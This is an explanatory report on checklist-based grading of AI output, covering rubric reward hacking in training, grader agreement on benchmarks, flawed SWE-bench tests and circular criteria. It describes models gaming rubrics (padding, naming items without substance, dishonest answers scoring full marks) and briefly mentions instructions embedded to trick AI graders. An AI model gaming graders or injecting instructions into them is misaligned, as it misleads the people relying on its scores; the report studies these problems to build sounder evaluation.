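Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, kept a cheap grader but removed a random 30% or 50% of the items at each training step, so that no trick would earn a reward every time. All the answers to a question were still graded on the same items. A stronger grader then scored the models on questions from other datasets. Late in training, dropping half the items raised the larger model's average score from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Dropping 60% in medicine was slightly worse than dropping none.

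Near-duplicate items weaken the method. If two items reward the same habit and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only a quarter of the time. Dropping similar items together improved the results further.

Dropout slowed the decline without stopping it. The science model trained on the full list had peaked at 67.5%, well above the later averages with or without dropout. Stopping at the peak would have helped more, but the developer has to know when the peak occurs, and the stronger grader cost 20 times as much as the cheap one. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper signal. They had the model write answers with the list in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the list. In every run, this gap reached its minimum within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

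MetaRubric is designed to prevent empty passes. Its grader scores each item on whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether evidence supports it, then counts only the lowest of the three scores. The system also rewords items and adjusts their weights during training. On PubMedQA, a test of questions about research abstracts, Qwen3-4B scored 78.4% with this method, compared with 72.4% after ordinary checklist training. However, a different training algorithm without these changes reached 76.6%, and each result comes from a single run.

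When Fan and Yoon trained a fresh model on the final version of the revised list, it scored 9.0 on a hard subset of HealthBench, below both ordinary training (10.6) and the full method (13.0). A list adapted to the mistakes one model makes late in training may be a poor starting point for another model.

### Remedies for a bad list

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the reversal to adding up the item scores. Before training, the team edited a model's medical answers and measured the effect on the reward. Naming something from the checklist without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

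The team's method, ProRubric, sorts the items into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all of its items. Each group also lists a failure, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the credit. If the three-item example had the dose and side effects in one group, a briefing with the wrong dose would lose all eight points for that group.

The table compares several ways of turning medical checklists into a reward. *Coverage* is the score on detailed checklists for each question. *Appropriateness* is the score on doctors' criteria that the team kept out of training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

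| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same items, in groups that must pass together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same items, with one score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Grouping the items without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so the weighted sum was part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, that the lists were incomplete, could account for the rest. A single score for the whole list did as well as ProRubric, so the benefit may come from no longer rewarding each item separately, rather than from requiring items to pass together. In science, though, neither a single score nor simple grouping helped much, and ProRubric did better.

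Changing the weights didn't help (appropriateness was 25.3), and experts can get weights wrong. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that 10 of 48 expert-written lists gave more weight to requirements that a panel considered less essential.

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to repair the list before training begins. An attacking model writes a bad answer that passes every item, and a separate judge confirms that the fault is serious. For example, a list that checks only for the capital of France would pass an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia. Another model then revises the list, and the system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now fails and a reviewer approves.

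After up to seven rounds, the repaired lists picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, against 70.1% for the original lists and 74.0% for the best rival method. When a model described possible faults instead of writing a bad answer, the figure was 71.7%. The lists barely grew, so the improvement came from better items rather than more of them. Models trained on the repaired lists had the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons, but the team didn't track whether hacking appeared later in training. The method also needs many model calls for each list, and a mistaken judge can introduce a bad item.

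### When the producer only sees the list

The hospital committee isn't training its agent, but showing the agent the checklist can still change the briefing considerably. When Mahmoud and colleagues gave the untrained model the medical lists, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.75. Training with the cheap grader, without showing the model the lists, never raised the score above 0.38. The model may have added useful content when it had the lists, but nobody rated the overall quality of these answers. A high score from an agent that has seen the list is therefore weaker evidence about anything the list omits.

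An agent can also exploit a faulty list on its first attempt. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used questions that the supplied evidence couldn't answer. One asked for the probability that ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, prevents certain Covid-19 outcomes, which the documents didn't give. An AI-written checklist awarded points for "0.0%", as if a lack of trials proved that the drug never works. An attacking model gave that answer and scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer scored 36.

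Eleven models wrote lists for 150 such questions. In 8% to 26% of cases, depending on which model wrote the list, a dishonest answer scored at least as well as the honest one. The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on the system that decides which answers are dishonest. On a harder set of 45 questions, changing only that system moved one list-writer's rate from 33% to 76%. The dishonest answers were also deliberate attacks on questions chosen to invite overclaiming, so the rates don't predict how often an ordinary agent would mislead the committee.

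An agent that writes one briefing can't discover tricks gradually, the way a model can over hundreds of training steps. An agent that revises until it passes is an intermediate case, because it learns more from each rejection about what the grader will accept. An agent may also have picked up habits such as padding and needless disclaimers if its developer trained it on similar lists.

Some remedies suit acceptance better than others. The committee can have another model write a dangerous briefing that passes every item, then revise the list so that the briefing fails. Randomly dropping items makes little sense here, because the committee would skip checks that matter. It could instead hide a few items from the agent and still apply all of them.

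Requiring every essential item to pass is easier when accepting work than when training a model. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that when all the items were put into one group, every answer received the same reward in about two-thirds of the sets of answers, which left the model nothing to learn from in those sets. The committee doesn't need its verdicts to train the agent, so identical verdicts on several briefings would do no harm.

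## Checklists in use: measured agreement and quality assurance routines

Researchers also use expert-written checklists to compare finished AI systems. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks that every system attempts, and when the tasks are open-ended, each one often has its own checklist. Several recent benchmarks report how often people gave the same verdict on the same item. However, they usually have no comparison group of experts who judge the work without a checklist, so their results can't show whether the checklist improved the verdicts.

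### HealthBench

HealthBench, the set of medical conversations that OpenAI published in 2025, has 48,562 items, each worth between −10 and +10 points, so an answer can lose points for a fault. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed a test of the marking in which 186 of the project's 262 physicians judged whether answers met 34 recurring items, on matters such as emergency referrals and asking for missing context. The physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases, where a case is one item applied to one answer. Nearly every case received verdicts from two physicians.

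They disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of their verdicts were passes, two people passing items at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time, so kappa is only about 0.37. This figure covers the 34 recurring items and is weak evidence of how well people agree on the thousands of items that were each written for a single conversation.

HealthBench's AI grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. Its F1 score against their verdicts, averaged over the two labels, was 0.709, while the physicians' scores against one another ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the topic. When two physicians disagree, any grader has to contradict one of them, so if every case had two verdicts, even a grader that was right whenever the physicians agreed would match only about 89% of individual verdicts. A grader with a good average can still favour certain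 answers, as GPT-5 did when it marked its own HealthBench answers generously.

### Why the physicians disagreed

Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The choice of item explained 15.8%, which left 81.8% unexplained. They treat this remainder as noise in the physicians' judgement, which overstates the noise. Their statistical model had no term for the individual answer, so the remainder also includes ordinary differences in whether the answers deserved a pass.

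They also analysed which cases the physicians disagreed on. The choice of item explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, but missing information made a clear difference. In a separate exercise, physicians had sorted some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, 13.4% when the only uncertainty was in medical knowledge itself, and 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. Physicians apparently find it harder to agree on the quality of an answer when the patient has left out something important than when the medical question itself is open.

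Even so, the kind of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician judged the same case twice, so some of the remaining variation may come from physicians who would have judged the same case differently a second time. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice. For biopsies with atypia, a borderline kind of abnormality, they repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time.

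The hospital committee should therefore check what information its verifiers have before it rewrites a disputed item. If the clinician and the statistician keep disagreeing about whether the trials covered the right patients, perhaps nobody has told them exactly which patients the hospital treats.

### Agreement on recent benchmarks

Five benchmarks from 2026 give comparable figures for very different kinds of work. *SLR-EVAL* (2026) tests AI agents on finding flaws in proposed changes to software such as Linux, and its items record what expert reviewers said about the same proposals. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses items written by attorneys for 413 questions about US law. *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 649 Chinese legal questions from consultations and exams. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems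 on analysing a military situation before anyone proposes a plan. *FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) grades financial research reports.

The table shows who was compared with whom. The HealthBench kappa is the estimate above.

| Benchmark | Comparison | Sample | Same verdict | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SLR-EVAL* | Two human reviewers | 852 verdicts | 89.6% | 0.75 |
| *SLR-EVAL* | One AI verdict and one reviewer | 852 verdicts | 89.9% | 0.74 |
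| *Legal Research Bench* | Pairs of attorneys | 341 items | 83.4% | 0.64 |
| *Legal Research Bench* | AI grader and the majority of three attorneys | 341 items | 87.4% | 0.72 |
| *FinResearchBench II* | Pairs of financial analysts | 4,052 items | 81.1% | 0.62 |
| *FinResearchBench II* | One AI grader and one analyst | 4,052 items | 84.8% | 0.69 |
| *LEXRUBRIC* | AI grader and one legal expert | 300 answers | 79.4% | 0.59 |
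| *MA-Bench* | Four military planners | 190 items | – | 0.42 |
| *MA-Bench* | AI grader and the planners' majority | 164 items | 78.0% | 0.54 |
| HealthBench | Pairs of physicians | 29,511 cases | 77.5% | about 0.37 |

These figures don't show which checklist is best, because the work and the graders differ and kappa depends on how many items pass. A reviewer for *SLR-EVAL* had to decide whether an agent had made the same point as the software experts, which is probably easier than deciding whether a military brief explains a risk properly.

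Some of the comparisons between AI and human graders are also unfair. Drozdov and colleagues report that their AI grader exceeded the attorneys' level of agreement, but they measured the AI grader's agreement with the attorneys' majority and the attorneys' agreement with one another. If each attorney were right 91% of the time and the AI grader 89%, with independent errors, the attorneys would agree with each other 83.6% of the time and the AI grader would agree with their majority 87.2% of the time. These are almost exactly the published figures, so the AI grader could be slightly less accurate than a single attorney.

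*MA-Bench* reports how well its AI grader agreed with four planners and how well the planners agreed with one another. The grader's kappa with the planners' majority verdict was 0.54, excluding 26 items on which the planners split evenly. Its average kappa with individual planners was 0.40, just below the planners' average of 0.43 with one another. *LEXRUBRIC* has no matching figure for agreement among experts, so it is hard to tell whether 0.59 is a good result.

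Agreement on the final decision matters more to a committee that has to accept or reject a briefing. On *Legal Research Bench*, an answer is correct only if it meets every item and its citations are valid. For 39 of 45 answers, the AI grader and the majority of attorneys agreed on whether the answer met every item. Scores under this strict rule can be much lower than a points total. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of 13 models released between February and June 2026, earned 85.4% of the available points but got only 42.9% of the questions completely right. Across all the models, 4.3% of answers met every item but failed because a web address was invalid or didn't lead to the cited authority.

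Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that experts would have to rate whole briefs against the original documents to show that a high-scoring brief is a good one.

The figures also come from organised grading studies, and a busy hospital may check its AI output less carefully. In a 2025 OffCall survey of more than 1,000 physicians, cited by Borgohain and Mariathas, 45% used OpenEvidence, an AI tool for medical questions, and 15.6% used ChatGPT for clinical queries. These usage figures don't show how physicians or their hospitals check the answers.

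### Which items cause more disagreement

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues sorted their items by importance and by whether each described useful content or a harmful mistake. The table shows how often the AI grader agreed with the planners' majority.

| Kind of item | Items | Same verdict | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically important content | 51 | 75% | 0.49 |
| Important content | 47 | 85% | 0.65 |
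| Slightly important content | 24 | 92% | 0.83 |
| Harmful mistake | 20 | 70% | 0.37 |
| Critically harmful mistake | 22 | 64% | 0.21 |

The groups are small, but it is worrying that agreement was highest on minor content and lowest on the most harmful mistakes.

The wording of the items about mistakes was part of the cause. A "pass" on these items meant that the brief had made the mistake, and the graders' notes suggested that this confused them. The team also found thirteen items worded the other way round and corrected them before the main grading.

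The AI grader's method of recording verdicts may have added to the problem. It listed only the items that a brief failed, and every unlisted item counted as a pass. If the grader overlooked an item about a mistake, the brief was recorded as making that mistake. On the 42 items about mistakes, the planners' majority found 7 mistakes and the AI grader recorded 19. Some of this gap may have disappeared when the team corrected the wording. The committee can avoid the problem by requiring an explicit verdict on every item.

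Agreement was about the same for items that required the brief to draw an inference (kappa 0.51) as for items about facts stated in a single document (kappa 0.53). This makes sense because the verifier only has to decide whether the brief contains the inference, not make it. An item about a difficult judgement can therefore be fairly reliable if an expert has already written down what the judgement should be.

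Items that leave the judgement to the verifier seem to get slightly less consistent verdicts. HealthBench's physicians disagreed more about items with more evaluative wording, although the effect was small. When Luan and colleagues had an AI model mark the same reports three times, it changed its verdict on 10.0% of items about insight, compared with 6.9% of items about following instructions.

### Why unanimous items look so reliable

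Luan and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.97 between three AI graders and three financial analysts, far higher than any figure in the benchmark table. They calculated it from only the 2,867 of 4,052 items on which both groups were unanimous. When they compared each group's majority verdict on all the items, kappa was 0.81.

Selecting unanimous items would produce a very high agreement figure even with ordinary graders. Suppose six graders are each right 90% of the time and err independently. Any two will agree 82% of the time. But when both groups of three are unanimous, their verdicts will match 99.7% of the time, because a mismatch requires all three members of one group to make the same error. In Luan and colleagues' test, pairs of analysts agreed 81.1% of the time and the unanimous verdicts matched 98.7% of the time. A kappa of 0.97 can therefore occur even when analysts disagree on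 almost one item in five.

The team also used unanimity to choose the final checklist. AI models wrote 14,450 items, and the team kept the 3,687 on which three AI graders agreed for all ten reports on the same question. It then removed items that all ten reports passed or all ten failed, leaving 2,600. Because three-quarters of the drafts failed the first test, high agreement on the remaining items is little evidence that AI models can write clear ones. Unanimity among AI graders also doesn't guarantee that people will find an item clear. In the comparison with analysts, the analysts disagreed among themselves on 17% of the items on which the AI graders were unanimous.

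### Calibration, double grading and adjudication

Examination boards expect graders to disagree and have routines for handling this. Nagl describes how high-stakes exams use *calibration*, in which graders mark the same scripts to compare their standards. Organisers also mix in scripts with known marks to check whether graders have become stricter or more lenient over time. Two people then grade each script independently, and *adjudication* settles their differences. The new US bar exam, NextGen, has adopted these routines for its written answers.

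The clinician and the statistician could calibrate by separately marking three old briefings, discussing every item on which they differed, and writing the agreed interpretation into the checklist. The benchmark figures give a rough estimate of how many disputes the hospital pharmacist would still have to settle. With 20 items, two verifiers who agree as often as the *SLR-EVAL* reviewers would disagree on about two items per briefing, or on four or five if they agree only as often as HealthBench's physicians.

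Nagl notes that the second of two graders agrees more with the first when they can see the first grade, so letting the statistician see the clinician's marks would make the checklist look more reliable than it is. For the same reason, Nagl recommends that examiners form their own view before looking at an AI grader's proposal.

The pharmacist also shouldn't assume that the person is right when a person and an AI grader disagree. A review of the largest differences between professors' and an AI grader's marks on US law exams found errors by both. Nagl would also refer other cases to the examiner, including grades near the pass mark and answers that contradict themselves, however confident the AI grader is. Referrals can leave people with most of the work, as in one calculus exam where reaching human accuracy meant sending about 70% of the items to human graders.

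The committee should repeat the calibration whenever an AI grader's developer updates the model, because the new version may be stricter or more lenient than the last. Nagl cites a study in which updates shifted severity by up to 133 points out of 1,000. The committee should also test the grader on a briefing that contains an instruction to the grader, such as a request for full marks. In another study that Nagl cites, attacks of this kind succeeded 56.9% of the time on average against AI graders that used scoring guides.

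### Versions and regrading

Verifiers need to use the same version of the checklist and the same sources. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues froze each checklist before the main grading, used a program to check that nobody had changed the documents since, and linked every score to a particular version of them. Drozdov and colleagues attached a date to questions whose answers might change with the law. The committee should date its sources too, because a journal may correct a trial report after someone has checked the briefing against it.

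Nagl recommends recording the reason for every change to an AI grader's proposed verdict. The grader may have applied the item wrongly, the item itself may have changed, or the examiner may have made a reasoned exception for one script. Only a changed item requires regrading the other scripts. Keeping these reasons separate also helps the committee notice when repeated exceptions mean an item needs rewriting.

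Separate items make regrading easier. If the committee corrects one item out of 20, its verifiers repeat only that check for each briefing, whereas someone who gave an overall judgement would have to reconsider the whole document. With an AI grader, even a complete regrade is manageable. A second model regraded all 1,050 briefs in one part of the *MA-Bench* study, giving about 132,000 verdicts.

### What the checklists cost

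Writing the items takes a lot of expert time. Nagl reports that each task in PLawBench, a Chinese legal benchmark, took about three expert hours, including its checklist. *Legal Research Bench* took about four attorney-hours per question, or roughly 1,650 hours in all. Those hours covered the question, a reference answer, a list of sources, the checklist items and a review by at least one other attorney.

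For *LEXRUBRIC*, three legal experts worked on each question in turn, and each earned between $44 and $74 per question. The 872 questions cost about $154,000 in total, and 649 of them passed the quality checks. That comes to about $240 per question that passed, or $12 per item, including the reference answers.

In one of those checks, Chen, Li and colleagues had three AI models of different sizes answer each question. If a smaller model scored clearly higher than a larger one, or their scores were nearly the same, the team looked for faults in the checklist items. This is an easy way to find bad items, but it assumes that larger models give better answers. A sound checklist that correctly marked down a large model's mistake would also look faulty, so it helps that legal experts reviewed every revision.

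AI models can reduce the work of writing checklists by producing the first draft. For *SLR-EVAL*, models extracted draft items from expert reviews of each software proposal, then merged and edited them. Two researchers independently checked each of the 1,709 remaining drafts, and the team changed or dropped 24% of them. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, Du, Yu and colleagues (2026) similarly had eight trained annotators verify and correct the items for 1,296 steps in simulated medical consultations. Both projects still needed human review, and for *SLR-EVAL* the experts had already done the hardest work when they reviewed the proposals.

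Many benchmark items apply to only one question, so their writers have to start again for the next one. The committee's six items would work for most briefings on clinical trials, so it can write them once and reuse them. In the long run, checking will probably take more time than writing the items, because comparing 120 figures with twelve trial reports takes about as long for the fiftieth briefing as for the first.

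## Case reports of wrong items and circular criteria

A verifier can apply a checklist item correctly and still reach the wrong verdict if the item itself is wrong. The best-documented cases come from software, where a program's tests are pass-or-fail items. A computer applies these tests almost identically every time, so disagreement between verifiers can't explain the wrong verdicts.

### Tests that rejected working code

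SWE-bench is a 2023 benchmark of faults in open-source Python programs. For each problem, an AI system receives a description of the fault and the unrepaired code, and writes a repair without seeing the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is gone, while others check that the rest of the program still works. The system solves the problem only if every test passes.

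OpenAI tried to remove the unfair problems in 2024. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and the company kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tests caused the remaining failures.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. The reviewers found that 59.4% of the problems had tests or descriptions so flawed that the problems were extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

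In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a detail that the description didn't specify. For example, one description asked that a diagram-drawing tool read the notes in code that state what type of data each function expects. The project's own repair included a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests imported it by that name. A working repair that used another name failed before the tests checked what it did.

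In another 18.8%, the tests covered more than the description did. In one case, the programmers of a mathematics library had repaired three faults at once, and the tests checked all three, but the description mentioned only one. The remaining 5.1% of the audited problems had other flaws.

These tests suited their original purpose of checking one particular repair. They became wrong when OpenAI and others used them to judge every possible repair. The hospital committee would make the same mistake if it turned its reference answer into the item "The briefing recommends drug A".

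The 59.4% applies only to the hard problems. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full benchmark of 500 if the other 362 have no flaws. Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark was flawed, partly because the projects' maintainers had accepted the repair behind every problem. Their acceptance shows that the original repair was good, but it doesn't show that the tests would accept another good repair.

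If nobody could solve the 82 flawed problems from the description alone, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that wasn't explicitly requested in the description. The model's reasoning included the idea that a particular version of the software might have introduced this parameter, which it had probably learned from public release notes during training. The tests rejected programmers' solutions that solved the problem as described but lacked the parameter.

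Three experts may have missed these flaws because someone who knows the accepted fix finds its details natural. Failed attempts show what else a competent programmer might do, so if several good briefings fail the same item, the committee should check the item before blaming the agent.

However, looking only at failures finds items that are too strict and tends to miss those that are too lenient. A test that accepts a bad repair makes a problem easier, so that problem is unlikely to be among the 138 that o3 struggled with.

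### The replacement benchmark

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks that are longer and more realistic. The company withdrew its recommendation after a second audit, which it describes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents that could run the tests and inspect the code then examined each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers judged each flagged task before looking at the automatic analysis, and they found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. The true figure could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag.

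This audit also looked for tests that were too lenient. For 9.4% of all tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that an incomplete repair could pass. In the agents' review, the figure was 4.1%, so the engineers were better at noticing what the tests left out, or at least more inclined to object to it.

The scores imply that models were passing broken tasks. Over eight months, the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%, which means about 587 tasks passed. If 30% of the benchmark is broken, only about 512 tasks are sound, so at least 75 of those passes must have come from broken tasks. Some of the models' repairs may have been incomplete, and others may have matched an unstated requirement by luck or from memory.

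### Code that passed its tests but wasn't good enough to use

METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared the tests in SWE-bench Verified with the judgement of people who maintain the software. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 repairs by five AI models, and 265 of these repairs had passed the tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each repair into the project's main code. They also reviewed 47 human repairs that the projects had already merged. Nobody told them which repairs were human.

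The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human repairs. METR took this as a measure of how inconsistent such decisions are and divided the models' acceptance rates by it, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. The average acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the rate of passing the tests before this adjustment, and still 24.2 points below it afterward. About half of the repairs that passed the tests would not have been merged.

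The size of the adjustment is uncertain. With only 47 human repairs, the 68% has a margin of error of about 13 points. METR's published ranges don't include this error. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human repairs, because these were already part of their projects. If the true rate were 55%, the models' adjusted acceptance rates would rise by about a quarter.

The maintainers rejected code that had passed the tests mainly because it was badly written, broke something else, or didn't fix the fault. The tests were not meant to measure code quality, so the rejections for bad writing show that the checklist was incomplete. The other two reasons are more serious, because the tests were supposed to catch code that doesn't work.

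The comparison put the AI systems at a disadvantage in one respect, because they had one attempt while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be smaller today. METR found weak evidence that the gap was widening, but the trend was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included only models that were the best available when released.

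Using their overall judgement, the maintainers found faults that every test had missed. But they also rejected almost a third of the repairs that their own projects had merged. Most of those rejections probably concerned finishing touches, because the maintainers rated about 85% of the human repairs as at least 80% ready. The committee would learn more from the maintainers' reasons than from their verdicts, because a second person can check a specific objection such as "It broke something else".

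METR also had the maintainers review 31 repairs that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. The tests had rejected a valid repair on only one of those problems. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but the sample is small enough that the true rate could be as high as 19%. OpenAI had also chosen problems that a model kept failing. A test that could reject good code gives a wrong verdict only when someone submits good code, and many of the failed AI repairs may have been bad.

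### Official criteria and a wrong verdict

Giving an AI grader the right criteria doesn't guarantee a sensible result either. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, tested three AI models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. The exam includes 50 multiple-choice questions and a two-hour paper in which candidates write a judgment on a case. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a smaller model trained mainly on Polish text.

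The models did satisfactorily on the multiple-choice questions. Their written judgments are the three from Nagl's Polish example. The official committee failed all three, but an AI grader using the committee's criteria gave each at least 85 points out of 100. The committee's highest score was 48 points below the AI grader's lowest.

The judgments may have looked better than they were. For the part on formal requirements, the team's system extracted facts such as dates and fees from the case, then inserted prepared sentences for each outcome. If the case didn't mention a requirement, the system treated it as met. This would produce an orderly text with the expected sections even if the legal reasoning was unsound. Karp and colleagues list invented material, wrong citations of the law and weak argument among the models' problems.

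The high scores have at least two possible explanations. The grader may have given points for criteria the judgments didn't meet, in which case the committee needed a better verifier. Or it may have judged most criteria correctly, but points for the sound parts outweighed a fatal error, in which case the passing rule was wrong. A lawyer could tell which by regrading the judgments one criterion at a time. Three judgments are too few to estimate how often this happens.

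The team had developed its system on five earlier exams and considered the results satisfactory. Only the real committee's marks showed how bad the judgments were. Karp and colleagues argue that law requires answers that are always correct, not correct on average. The hospital committee faces a similar requirement with drug doses.

### Grading "quality" without a standard

The tests in SWE-bench produced definite results but measured the wrong thing. A verifier can apply a circular criterion only after making the judgement that the criterion was meant to supply, so the result is not independent of that judgement.

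Nagl describes an experiment in which open AI models graded students' solutions to German criminal-law cases. The models had a few examples of graded work but no sample solution or marking scheme. Their grades had a near-zero or even negative correlation with human graders' grades. In another study, a general AI grader's scores for the "correctness" of legal answers had a correlation of only 0.02 to 0.08 with legal experts' assessments.

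Without a sample solution, an AI grader must solve the case itself and compare the student's work with its own answer. If it gets the case wrong, it may mark down students who got it right. Nagl cites evidence that AI graders without a reference answer agree with experts only on questions they can answer themselves. The grade therefore depends on the grader's own ability to solve the case, which is the ability the exam was supposed to test in students.

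Task-specific guidance can break this loop. In another experiment that Nagl describes, GPT-5 graded German law exams with and without a sample solution and a marking scheme. Adding both raised its agreement with human graders, measured by weighted kappa, from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law.

The marking scheme helped more than the sample solution. In Lin's experiment, by contrast, removing the criteria hardly mattered as long as the graders kept the official answer. Perhaps marks in law depend more on how much each step is worth, which a sample solution doesn't show. But the evidence is weak, since there were only 87 scripts and the same guidance lowered GPT-5.1's agreement.

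A written standard can also leave gaps. Nagl reports that agreement among three examiners grading answers from a Thai bar exam, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.36 overall and 0.75 where the grading regulation was explicit. Where the regulation did not cover the point, 22 of 26 AI graders gave scores in or near the range consistent with the majority of examiners. None reproduced the minority's reading, which was also defensible. Someone who consulted only the AI graders would have thought the regulation was clearer than it was.

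### Judging a model's behaviour against broad rules

AI companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and AI graders can judge whether a model's answers comply. Many of the rules have to be broad. Suppose one rule is "Be as helpful as possible without causing harm", and a user asks how many painkillers an adult can safely take in a day. One grader passes an answer that gives the number because it is printed on the packet, while another fails the same answer because the user might be planning an overdose.

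Both graders can quote the rule, but before applying it, each must decide which answer has the right balance between help and harm. The developer wanted the rule to settle that question.

The loop is harder to see if the developer trains the model and the grader on the same document. If both learn that such questions should be refused, the grader will approve the model's refusals. Their agreement shows that they interpret the rule the same way, but the developer may have meant something else. Disagreement between graders would be more useful because it would show the developer which cases the rule doesn't settle.

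The developer can then decide those cases and add them to the document as examples, but examples can't replace the whole rule, because the rule also has to guide the model in situations nobody foresaw. Sadler made a similar point about essays. An AI grader can check the cases the developer has decided, but its verdict on any other case is an opinion, and the developer should report it as one.

### A search tool that helps to mark its own results

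A circular check can also produce a high score. Suppose the hospital buys a search tool that uses a language model to find clinical trials. To test it, the supplier has the same model label each article as relevant or irrelevant, then calculates what share of the articles labeled relevant the tool found.

Suppose 40 trials are relevant, but the model labels only 30 of them as relevant, perhaps because the other 10 refer to the drug by a laboratory code that it doesn't recognise. If the tool returns those 30 trials, this measure counts it as finding 30 out of 30 relevant trials, or 100%, when it actually found 30 out of 40, or 75%.

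Using a different model for the labels would help only if it recognised some of the 10 missing trials. Since models from different companies often make the same errors, the hospital needs labels that don't come from a language model. It could use two items:

- "Before anyone runs the search, the statistician lists every trial included in the two most recent published reviews of the treatment. Pass if the search returns every trial on the list."
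- "Two specialists separately apply the written eligibility rules to 200 articles, drawn at random from those that name the drug but that the search did not return. Pass if neither specialist finds an eligible trial."

The statistician still has to judge whether the published reviews are good, and should check that their writers didn't rely on the same model. The specialists must decide borderline cases, such as a trial that mixed adults and teenagers. The second item can miss trials by chance. If 600 articles name the drug and three of them are eligible trials, a random sample of 200 will miss all three about 30% of the time. It will also miss articles that use only the drug's laboratory code, unless somebody adds the drug's other names to the selection.

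### Self-assessment lists

In 2020, an expert group set up by the European Commission published the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, a set of questions for organisations to use in assessing their own AI systems. The questions cover seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy and transparency. One question is whether the organisation has taken measures to ensure that its data are up to date, of high quality, complete and representative.

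Such a question can be useful to a development team that hasn't thought about its data, but it is much less useful to an outsider who wants evidence. Suppose a company sells the hospital a system that predicts which patients will need intensive care, and answers "yes" to the question about data. The company had presumably decided that its data were good enough before using them, so its answer only repeats the judgement the hospital was trying to check.

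To break this loop, the hospital could replace "representative" with a comparison its staff can make. Its first attempt might be "Each age group's share of the training data is within five percentage points of its share of the hospital's admissions". This criterion is precise but wrong, because an age group that makes up 4% of admissions could be missing from the training data entirely and the system would still pass.

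A better version is "Every age group that made up at least 1% of the hospital's admissions last year has a share of the training data at least half as large as its share of admissions". For "high quality", the hospital could write "The diagnosis matches the patient's file in at least 297 of 300 randomly drawn training records". The company would have to supply the counts and give an independent reviewer access to the records.

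People would still have to judge whether age is the characteristic that matters most, and whether half is enough. A diagnosis could also match the patient's file and still be wrong if the doctor who wrote the file was mistaken. But the company and the hospital could now argue about a particular age group or record, and the company could fail the check.

### A company's claim that its risk is low

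In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its own models as low. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals or behaves in ways its developers didn't intend. The previous rating was "very low", and Anthropic thought the evidence could still plausibly support that rating.

The argument has eight main claims. One is that models are unlikely to be concealing strong capabilities, another is that severe, widespread and undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and a third is that Anthropic's analysis of possible threats is "sufficient". As headings, these claims don't specify any measurement or result that would show them to be false. Even if "unlikely" were defined numerically, nobody could look up the probability of a catastrophe the way the committee can look up 214 patients in a trial report.

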